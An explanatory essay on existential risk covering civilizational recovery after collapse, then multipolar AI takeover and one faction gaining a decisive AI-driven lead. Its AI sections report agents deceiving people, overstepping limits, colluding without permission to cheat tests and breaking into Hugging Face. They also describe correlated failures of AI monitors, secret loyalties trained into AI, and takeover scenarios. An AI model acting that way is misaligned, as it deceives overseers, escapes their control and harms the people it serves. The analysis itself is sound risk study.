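Rodriguez wrote the study between October 2019 and April 2020 and published it in 2022 as an unfinished draft, warning that some parts were probably "substantially wrong". She now thinks permanent stagnation "somewhat" more likely than she did then, but has given no new figure. *Civilisation resilience*, a page by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts her estimate of the chance of recovery at about 90 to 97 percent after a disaster that kills 90 to 99.99 percent of people. It adds that the whole picture could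 be mistaken because there has been so little research.

Some readers found even Rodriguez's original draft too gloomy. One commenter argued that invention took most of the time in the first industrial revolution, and that people with diagrams and abandoned machines could skip that part. He expected recovery in about 200 years. Another suggested that developing countries that caught up by copying richer ones were a better guide than the first industrial revolution. The analogy is useful, but those countries could buy machines and hire engineers from abroad, which nobody could do after a worldwide collapse. A third commenter, however, pointed out that the first industrial revolution used up cheap resources that a second one would lack.

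### Coal, climate and lost knowledge

Lewis Dartnell, a professor of science communication at the University of Westminster, examined the resource problem in *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilization from scratch. He told 80,000 Hours that people have already extracted almost all the easily accessible oil, but that a lot of coal remains close to the surface in places such as China and Russia. Metals worry him less, because survivors could smelt the rusted steel frame of a skyscraper as a very rich ore, even after a thousand years. Concrete would be plentiful but much harder to reuse.

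Coal mattered partly because early machines wasted so much of it. In an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which the blog Subrealism reposted as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell asks whether anyone would have developed the steam engine without easily mined coal for its wasteful prototypes. He also writes, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, that mirrors concentrating sunlight can raise steam but cannot easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace. Industry therefore has to burn something, but it could burn charcoal made from wood.

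Rodriguez is more confident about coal. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850, and it is an open pit that needs no deep shafts. This shows that accessible coal still exists. It is weaker evidence that survivors could industrialize again, because the mine reached that output with enormous modern machines, and one year's production is not enough to estimate how much coal will be left after further decades of digging. Survivors in New Zealand also could not easily use coal in Wyoming.

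Windmills and water wheels would help, but on a small scale. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, while an average American uses about 90,000, counting all forms of energy. A recovering society could industrialize on much less energy per person, and a small population would have a lot of forest per person for charcoal. Scarce coal looks more likely to delay recovery than to prevent it, although no society has industrialized without using fossil fuels on a large scale. Countries can reduce the danger by leaving accessible coal in the ground. The video channel A Happier World, which summarizes the philosopher William MacAskill's chapter on collapse, gives this as an extra reason to close coal power plants soon.

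Lasting climate change is Rodriguez's main reason for becoming more pessimistic. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. This would undermine the step she had considered safest, the return of farming, because her confidence in it rests on a stable and suitable climate. Unlike the cold of a nuclear winter, the heat would outlast all her estimates of recovery time, and it would affect every group of survivors. But some regions, especially nearer the poles, might remain suitable for crops, and she has not published an estimate of how much farmland would be lost.

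People can also lose skills while evidence of them remains visible. Inhabitants of the Torres Islands in the Pacific stopped being able to build seaworthy canoes. Builders mostly lost the skill of making concrete for well over a thousand years, although the Pantheon's concrete dome still stood in Rome. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes such losses to small populations. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a small group may have no exceptional pupil to make up for it.

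Books are the main reason to expect a better result this time. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts some 80,000 in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. Books in a dry climate can last for centuries. Dartnell doubts that ordinary libraries would be enough, because their books describe current methods and leave out the intermediate steps. A reader who can make charcoal but not steel gains little from a manual on jet engines. He would like collections that explain each step in order to be stored in marked places around the world.

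James Conant, the president of Harvard, considered a similar plan after the Second World War, at the start of the nuclear age. He asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the record of civilization and burying perhaps ten copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes. They dropped it, partly because they feared causing panic and partly because they expected the libraries of many university towns to survive. Harvard could have carried out the plan without any government's permission, and a single surviving copy might have been enough.

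Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in the book *How Worlds Collapse*, summarized his conclusions in a comment on the post by A Happier World. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or last forever, but rules out neither. Rodriguez, Dartnell and Belfield all lean toward recovery, but their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three independent researchers, because Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's work and she drew heavily on conversations with both men. Belfield considers it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be worse than today's, and a society could rebuild its industry but still lose much of its future potential.

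### When collapse happens more than once

A society that rebuilds will eventually regain the power to destroy itself. To see how this changes the odds, suppose that each industrial civilization has a probability *s* of reaching lasting safety before it collapses, and that after any collapse the survivors rebuild with probability *r*. The overall chance of ever reaching safety, *P*, satisfies

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*) *r* *P*

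because a civilization either succeeds at once or collapses, rebuilds and faces the same odds again. Solving for *P* gives *s* / (1 − *r*(1 − *s*)). If *s* is 20 percent and *r* is 90 percent, *P* is 71 percent, so repeated attempts help a great deal. But each civilization also uses up coal, ores and phosphate, the rock from which farmers get much of their fertilizer. If *r* starts at 90 percent and halves after every rebuilding, *P* falls to about 41 percent. These numbers are only illustrations. They show that a high chance of recovering from one collapse is compatible with a poor chance of recovering from a series. Rodriguez herself doubts that resources would be sufficient after many collapses, at least for technologies like today's.

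Researchers have built computer models of collapse since the 1970s, when *The Limits to Growth* forecast that shortages, overpopulation and pollution would together stop economic growth. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), a later paper in this tradition, mentions criticism that casts considerable doubt on such models' long-term predictions. Defenders answer that most runs of *The Limits to Growth* end in collapse even when the assumptions change, which is a reason to take the general pattern seriously but not the predicted dates.

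Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, with 200 runs of 1,000 years each for every future. A civilization starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. After a dormant period, it restarts with a fraction of the original stock. Blanco and colleagues measure the share of the 1,000 years in which the civilization is active.

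In seven of the ten futures, civilization collapsed in every run. "Living with the Land" was the least active of these. Its society has a low environmental impact but the fastest depletion rate in the model. It begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after about 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last only 24 years. This cycle repeats, leaving the society active for about 38 percent of the millennium. Across the seven futures, the rate of depletion and the fraction of resources recovered usually mattered most, though random disasters mattered more in one high-risk future.

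The simulation cannot show whether a collapse would be permanent, because it assumes that every civilization restarts after its dormant period. It also assumes that each restart receives the same share of the original stock, so the seventh attempt has as much to work with as the second. That might suit forests and soil, which can recover, but it does not suit coal. If each restart gave "Living with the Land" only a tenth of what it had at its previous start, its later active periods would last 24 years, then 2.4 years, then about three months. Its active years would total less than 267, however long the simulation ran.

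The study by Blanco and colleagues is equally weak evidence about central authority. They assume that highly centralized societies keep more of their technology in a collapse than most others and recover in 40 to 60 years, compared with 50 to 100 for societies ruled by a few. They say these values are not based on observation. Their centralized police state, "Big Brother is Watching", collapses almost ten times in 1,000 years, but largely because they gave it a small stock, a low recovery fraction and frequent disasters.

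### A pandemic and a nuclear war together

Most estimates consider one disaster at a time, but two together could kill far more people than either alone. The worst nuclear winter that researchers have modeled in detail would leave at least a billion people alive. If a disease then infected nearly all of them and killed 99 percent, 10 million would remain. If it killed 99.99 percent, 100,000 would remain, just above the range in which Rodriguez expects extinction to become more likely than not. Without the war, a disease that deadly would leave about 800,000.

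This multiplication assumes that neither disaster changes the effect of the other. In practice, hunger would weaken people's resistance, and the war would have destroyed many of the laboratories and factories that could make a vaccine. Refugees would crowd into the few regions where crops still grew, which would help the disease spread. But planes and ships would mostly have stopped, so the disease might never reach some places. Survivors would also have more reason than usual to avoid strangers. Rodriguez names this avoidance as one of her main uncertainties, because it could keep many groups below the minimum viable population.

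The two disasters could also have a single cause, as in her third case, a war in which states use both nuclear and biological weapons. Multiplying the yearly probability of a nuclear war by that of an engineered pandemic would therefore underestimate the chance of both happening.

The two disasters would also threaten many of the same refuges, since Australia and New Zealand are among the best places to survive either one. If the disease was already spreading there when the war began, distance would no longer protect survivors in the places where they could still farm.

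## Loss of human control to many competing AI systems

In a multipolar AI takeover, people lose control to many AI systems, none of which rules the others. This could happen because competing companies and states hand more and more decisions to AI, or because many AI systems act together against people. Humanity could lose its future this way while the population and the economy were still growing, whereas after a pandemic or a nuclear war its future would depend on how many people survived and what they could rebuild.

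*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if automated systems disrupt the food supply so badly that nobody can manage it. Control also exists at different levels, so a director who lets software choose the company's suppliers has given up a minor decision but still decides what the company does. Chin and colleagues point out that losses far short of a takeover have been possible for a long time. Only an irreversible loss at the highest level, affecting all of humanity, would be an existential catastrophe.

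### Companies that no longer need people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how competition between companies could cause humans to lose control of the economy. His story begins with software that helps managers by analyzing a company's cash flow, communications and working relationships. It becomes good enough to manage the staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies make deals faster and increasingly trade with one another. Soon, companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can supply everything the others need. Critch calls this self-sufficient network the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all its human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

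At first people have few complaints, because goods are cheap and plentiful. This also makes it hard to sue the companies under antitrust law, which focuses on harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the records they relied on. Each company is roughly trying to maximize production in its industry, but its actual objective is encoded in opaque parameters left over from its early training. By the time everyone realizes that these objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need more than machines do, until humans die out.

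Critch retells the story with different details, but every version ends in extinction. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow them or lose importance. Some people ask for a shutdown, but governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

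Critch attributes this loss of control to competitive pressure rather than to any particular company or AI system. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them. Similarly, making one AI system safe or closing one company may not be enough if others take over its role. He would therefore try both to reduce the pressure to compete and to design AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside.

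The least convincing step in this scenario is the one from cheap goods to ruin. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully, trade in the same network and pay its profits to people. Competition explains why companies would automate, but not why they would stop benefiting anyone. For that to happen, the AI systems must pursue objectives their owners do not share, or people must lose control of the proceeds in some other way.

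### The economy, the state and culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if each AI system did what its users asked. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions need human work. If AI systems did that work instead, institutions would have much less reason to serve people.

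In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work, but AI might eventually compete for nearly all mental work. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules for human workers but face few such costs for software. As people come to expect automation, they have less reason to train for the jobs under threat, which makes them easier to replace.

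Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on investments or government payments but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford even necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need has pushed them to provide education and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or similar income. Their rulers have little need for taxes, so they can pay for the loyalty of the elite and the army and do less for everyone else. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders as people sometimes do, and AI surveillance could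 let a government stop protests before they grew. Oil revenue does not always have this effect, however. Norway was already an established democracy when it discovered large oil fields, and it has remained one.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their community failed, which limited the harm it could do. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People published their conversations with it, the text entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions could bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

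The obvious remedies can make the problem worse. If citizens lose their wages, the state can tax AI profits and share out the money, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what they read and hear. If voters instead get more direct power over the state, whoever influences their opinions also gains power. Companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Each loss of control therefore makes the others harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the result could be effectively irreversible and could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a plausible concrete plan to prevent it.

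This argument also needs an explanation of why people could not remain the owners. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its enormous initial wealth. This example is good evidence that owners can lose influence when the economy changes quickly, but weaker evidence for absolute disempowerment, because the aristocrats did not become destitute.

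### Why two states might both give up control

States could hand over control to AI systems even if all of them would rather not. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to keep people in charge of their army and economy or let AI systems make the decisions. In this table, higher numbers are better and state A's result comes first.

| | B keeps human control | B hands control to AI |
|---|---|---|
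| **A keeps human control** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hands control to AI** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps human control, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by handing control to AI systems, because its faster army and economy give it the lead. If B hands over control, A gets 0 by keeping human control and 1 by handing it over too. Handing over control is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 1, although they could each have had 3 by keeping human control.

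This depends on how much leaders expect to gain by handing control to AI systems when their rival does not. If they expected to lose control of their own systems, they might value handing over alone at 2 instead of 4. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would then hold back too, since 3 is better than 2. Convincing evidence of the danger could thus turn a problem of enforcement into one of trust, just as certainty about nuclear winter would give a government a reason not to strike first. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, each small step brings real benefits and the danger becomes clear only late, so leaders might still value handing over alone at 4.

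### Futures that nobody chooses

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Assadi, applies the same reasoning to history as a whole. He calls it an "evolutionary future" when competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In his historical example, farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen to live as farmers.

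Farming shows that competition can impose a way of life on almost the whole species without any ruler, but not that the result lasts forever, since industry later transformed farming societies. Assadi replies that new technology keeps changing which practices succeed, and that if technological progress ever stopped, the successful practices might stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what the decision-makers want, so that a later chance to choose would come too late. In an extreme case that he takes from Bostrom, digital minds run the world and lose consciousness because it does not help them compete. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and it would be an existential catastrophe only if it fell drastically short of what humanity could otherwise have achieved.

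Assadi identifies three possible brakes. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but nobody wants. But the ban would have to last, and even a government that survived for a million years would cover only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a world government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licenses, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving one spot along each day. They enforced these rules themselves. States find this harder because no one can hold them to their promises. If two states agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory accordingly and avoid fighting. But the weaker state cannot trust the stronger one not to use its gains to demand more.

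One proposed solution is for each state to deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. In the payoff table, a state always gains 1 point by handing control to AI, so a deposit worth more than 1 point would remove the temptation if every violation were caught. If inspectors caught only half of violations, the deposit would have to be worth more than 2 points. A state that expected AI to make it dominant might not be deterred by any deposit.

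States might also build machines together to enforce their agreements, but they would have to trust the software. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament in which contestants wrote inspection software that looked sound but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

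The third brake is a strong defensive advantage. A society that nobody can conquer can keep practices that its rivals have abandoned. Distance from the mainland protected hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands until ships could reach them. Nuclear weapons may offer similar protection today. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A secure state could more easily restrict AI, though it would still have to control its own companies.

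If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these brakes, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing:

*P*(no world government) × *P*(no coordination, given that) × *P*(no defensive advantage, given both)

Multiplying chances of 50, 60 and 70 percent, chosen only for illustration, gives 21 percent. This excludes futures in which humanity first dies out or uncontrolled AI systems seize power. Assadi concludes that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one brake will exist. If each brake were only 80 percent likely to exist, even after the others had failed, the figure would be below 1 percent. But the failures may have a common cause, since deep distrust between great powers would make both a world government and a treaty less likely.

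Some people go further and argue that competition between states is already a form of lock-in. They argue that a state that stopped competing would risk conquest, and that no powerful state will give its power to an international body that could protect them all. If so, pursuing a world government adds less risk of lock-in than its critics suppose. No state has ever ruled the whole world, which gives the argument some support. But the results of the competition have kept changing, and so far it has not prevented most people from living longer and better. It would be a permanent loss only if every way of continuing it led to ruin or to the exclusion of people. It would then also be harder to end than a tyranny, because there would be no ruler to overthrow.

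### AI systems that act together

Competition could lead to a multipolar takeover by removing people from power without any AI system trying to do so. In the other route, many AI systems work against people at the same time, which may happen because they coordinate or because they share a fault.

Companies can run thousands of copies of one trained model and build agents for many different jobs on it, and all of them share any fault from its training. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, warns that a single unusual input can make all such agents fail together. They would reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and a human supervisor would see agreement rather than failure. Companies often use one model to check the work of another, but this gives little protection if both have the same weakness. Suppose five AI monitors each overlook a harmful action 10 percent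 of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five overlook it once in 100,000 cases. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the action exploits a weakness they share (a common-cause failure), all five overlook it in at least 2 percent of cases.

Deliberate cooperation would require AI systems to communicate, trust one another and share an aim. Some writers expect this to be easy for very advanced systems, which could show one another their code to prove that they would keep their promises. Assadi doubts this because, if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be as hard for them to read and change as our brains are for us.

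In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into an episode the next month, in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in separate test environments communicated without permission and cooperated to cheat. The episode included a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. A joint takeover would also require unsupervised communication and cooperation, though cheating on a test is very different from seeking control over people.

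### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback loops that make matters worse and leaving out the people who would fight back. Technological change has often provoked opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later smashed threshing machines. AI has already led to strikes in creative industries. The workers it threatens are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. Jedlička thinks people who depend on AI companies for their living may form an opposing bloc, and the two sides may come into serious conflict.

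He also doubts that events would follow the same path everywhere. The European Union may be better able to cushion job losses, and the Chinese government can control deployment more tightly. Fear of advanced AI could also lead to restrictions that prevent it from ever being built, much as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the mere expectation of a technological breakthrough.

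This is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose power smoothly and uniformly, but a weaker reason to think that they would win. The machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and the machines stayed. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI surveillance and automated forces would make protest less effective, so resistance would have a much better chance early on, while governments and companies still needed human workers. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that people could lose control for good even while living peacefully alongside AI.

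### Whether rival AI systems would check one another

A writer at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on new technologies, defends a world of many AI systems in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. The post argues that a single dominant AI project would be a single point of failure, would probably test its systems less thoroughly than many outsiders could, and might impose its values on everyone. Personal AI assistants could also find partners for their owners, negotiate deals and verify that others would keep to them. Easier and more reliable agreements might help people and states avoid traps like the one in the payoff table. The writer concedes that such a world would be unstable, because any of the systems might attempt a takeover, and that AI could help more people launch devastating attacks.

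A reader added that having several independent systems makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what people want. It also makes it more likely that at least one is badly aligned. If four systems each have an independent 50 percent chance of being well aligned, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one is well aligned and the same chance that at least one is badly aligned. If all four are copies of one model, they are either all well aligned or all badly aligned. A mixture helps only if the well-aligned systems can restrain the others. The reader suggested that people who could not defeat either of two very powerful AI systems might still decide a conflict between them by taking a side.

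They could do so only if they still controlled something that affected the outcome, and gradual disempowerment would take that control away. Rivalry alone would not protect them, just as competition among the farming societies in Assadi's example did not save the hunter-gatherers. People would need at least one powerful AI system that worked for them. Technology that makes agreements easier to verify could help prevent a takeover, but it could also help AI systems cooperate against people.

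### Whether people could take control back

Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control needs, and each suggests a way the loss could become permanent. People must be able to set and change their goals, but they might stop trying to regain control if AI systems shaped most of what they read and heard and kept them comfortable. They must also be able to notice problems, decide what to do and act, but in Critch's story, officials can no longer tell what the companies are doing. To prevent this, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of the economy and of major decisions that AI systems account for, long before the loss of control is complete.

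Third, people need enough power to overcome any obstacles. Switching off the production web would also cut off the goods that most people lived on. The result might resemble one of the collapses that Rodriguez studied, which humanity would probably survive. The harm would be greater if small-scale farmers also came to depend on automated supplies. Fourth, the systems that carry out people's decisions must share their goals. A government that decided to restore human control would need police and soldiers who obeyed it, and automated forces might not.

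Totalitarian regimes often softened when a leader died and a more moderate one took over. AI systems need not die, and if a system's goals began to drift, its operators or the system itself could restore an earlier version. Competition might still change which AI systems held power, but a new group would have no reason to include people unless people had something to offer. People could therefore remain excluded even as power passed from one group of AI systems to another.

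No society has ever lost control in this way, so the case for this risk rests on argument rather than observation. The most likely escape is for a country to keep people in charge and be able to defend itself, for instance with nuclear weapons. It could preserve human skills and show others an alternative. It would need to feed itself, maintain its defenses against faster-growing rivals, and stop its own companies from causing the same loss of control.

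### If one AI system subdues the rest

A world of competing AI systems might not stay divided. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. If AI brought a similar burst of growth, a country that started at 15 percent might reach 95 percent. An AI system that improved itself much faster than its rivals could gain a similar lead. But several systems might grow at the same time, and the Foresight Institute post suggests that smaller competitors could catch up if progress took long enough.

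Whether a permanent loss of human control counts as a failure of a divided world depends on the order of events. If one AI system first defeated its rivals and then took control from people, the loss would come from a central authority. If people had already lost control permanently to many systems, the failure would have happened in a divided world, and a later victory by one of those systems would change only who ruled.

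AI systems could also unite without a war by making agreements that none of them could break. Such an alliance might count as a central authority under Bostrom's broad definition, so a coordinated takeover is a doubtful counterexample to the claim that only centralized failures last. Loss of control through competition does not have this problem, because the AI systems could remain rivals throughout.

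## One faction wins and cannot be removed

Rivalry between independent powers could also end with one state, alliance or small group overtaking all the others and making its rule so secure that nobody could ever end it. According to 80,000 Hours, an oppressive regime would have to emerge, come to dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself. No regime has ever completed the last two steps, but the first is common. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half of the world's countries as autocracies.

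### How one contender could pull ahead

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other strengths that is large enough for one actor to dominate the world. The obvious way to get one is to build a superior military. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country that led in AI could gain this advantage through economic growth alone. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, calls the paper's conclusions tentative.

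Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 10 percent. After *t* years the first is larger than the second by a factor of

(1.30 / 1.10)^*t*

which reaches 10 after about 14 years. By then the slower economy has nearly quadrupled, so its people are much better off than when they started. But the faster one has grown 39-fold and can outspend it ten to one on weapons.

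Nobody knows whether growth could be that fast. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) uses "explosive growth" to mean 30 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for the world economy since 1900. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labor, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. RAND simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest a much smaller effect, with AI agents adding about 3.8 percentage points to growth. If two countries had economies of equal size growing at 3 percent a year and only one gained those points, its economy would be ten times as large as the other's after about 64 years.

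Forethought's main argument is that growth would keep accelerating after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any task a person can. Today a country that gets richer cannot quickly add workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend its output on more machine labor, which would produce more output and pay for still more labor. In the simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy that starts at size *Y*0 reaches the size

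*Y*(*t*) = *Y*0 / (1 − *k* *Y*0 *t*)

after *t* years, where *k* is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and grows by 6 percent a year, while everyone else together has 40 percent and grows by 4 percent.

| Years | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 15 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 98% |

Under the formula, the leader's economy becomes infinite shortly afterwards, so actual growth would have to slow before that point. The leader would outgrow the rest only if growth first became extremely fast, with output doubling at least every couple of years. Forethought finds that plausible but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

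In this model, the leader must start with more than half of world output, because the other countries can trade with one another and grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought estimates that the US share would reach about 70 percent if AI raised it as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

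### Why a lead might not last

Countries that lag in technology can copy what the leaders had to invent. When OpenAI announced o1, an AI model trained to reason at length, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods. Forethought expects the same with physical technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and German workers would use their systems to learn how to build better robots in German factories. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Forethought therefore thinks a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

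A delay matters more when both economies are growing faster. If a rival follows the leader's path *L* years behind, the leader's economy is (1 + *g*)^*L* times as large as the rival's, where *g* is the yearly growth rate.

| Growth of both economies | Leader's size if the rival is 4 months behind | Leader's size if the rival is 2 years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.01 times | 1.06 times |
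| 30% a year | 1.09 times | 1.69 times |
| Doubling every year | 1.26 times | 4 times |
| Doubling every month | 16 times | 17 million times |

A four-month lead would be almost harmless at any growth rate a large economy has ever reached, but it could be decisive if output doubled every month. Forethought guesses that after AGI, the stock of machines and factories would take about a year to double, though it has since become more open to faster growth.

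A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying would become much harder once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and a foreign spy could not get hired. The reader thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The point about spies is reasonable, but customers would still have the products, and engineers can learn a great deal by taking them apart.

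Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Most of the sun's energy is one such resource, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's usable energy, its rivals might later match its technology but would have far less energy to use it with. Other countries would have strong reasons to object before this happened, and Forethought leaves open whether the first to arrive could take more than its share.

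### From a lead to a takeover

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's leaders would decide whom the system obeyed. If AI then improved very quickly, they might control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, before anyone else could react. They might use it to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. They could choose to share this power, for instance by publishing the AI model, but nobody could force them to. Forethought calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast, how long and how independently of outsiders the AI could improve.

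A private company would have more trouble than a state in gaining permanent control, because its own government could watch it and take it over. It would also need factories and machines, which are spread across the world. Forethought imagines a company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, which doubles every month by building copies of itself. After nine months the company would have $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion or so in the rest of the world. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take nine years, which would give a government plenty of time to step in.

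A group could also seize the leading state first. Ordinary coups depend on soldiers, police and officials, many of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one person, that person would need far fewer accomplices. The systems might openly obey a head of government, or someone who helped train them might have given them a secret loyalty. The new rulers could then forbid every sale that helped rival states catch up, which a democracy would find difficult, so a domestic coup would have worldwide consequences.

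80,000 Hours thinks the most likely way for a totalitarian regime to shape the long-term future is to take control of one great power and keep it. The regime could oppress its own people indefinitely and influence matters such as the use of space without conquering other countries. This would be a smaller loss than a world tyranny because most of humanity would remain outside its control, but it could still be permanent for the people living under it.

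### Whether rivals would stand by

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to conquest. A country with a tenth of its rival's output can still destroy the rival's cities if some of its warheads would survive a first strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple an opponent's power grid or defeat its army but would still have to fear its warheads, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them. A state might gain this monopoly by using AI to track every enemy submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defense that stopped whatever survived its first strike. No state has done either, and if a defense let through even a few warheads, the attacker could lose several cities.

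Deterrence is less effective against a country that grows faster or claims resources in space. A government would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over each new factory its rival built, and by the time the overall gap was alarming, it might be too late to close it.

Hendrycks and his coauthors propose a form of deterrence that would work earlier, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect that any state racing toward a strategic monopoly would provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals would begin with spying. They might then bribe insiders to secretly corrupt the training data, much as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program. If that failed, they could attack the cooling systems or power stations of data centers, first through computer networks and finally with missiles. Burying a data center would take three to five times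 as long as building it on the surface and would still leave it exposed to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this threat already exists by default and that states can make it more stable by agreeing on warning steps, allowing inspections and building data centers far from cities.

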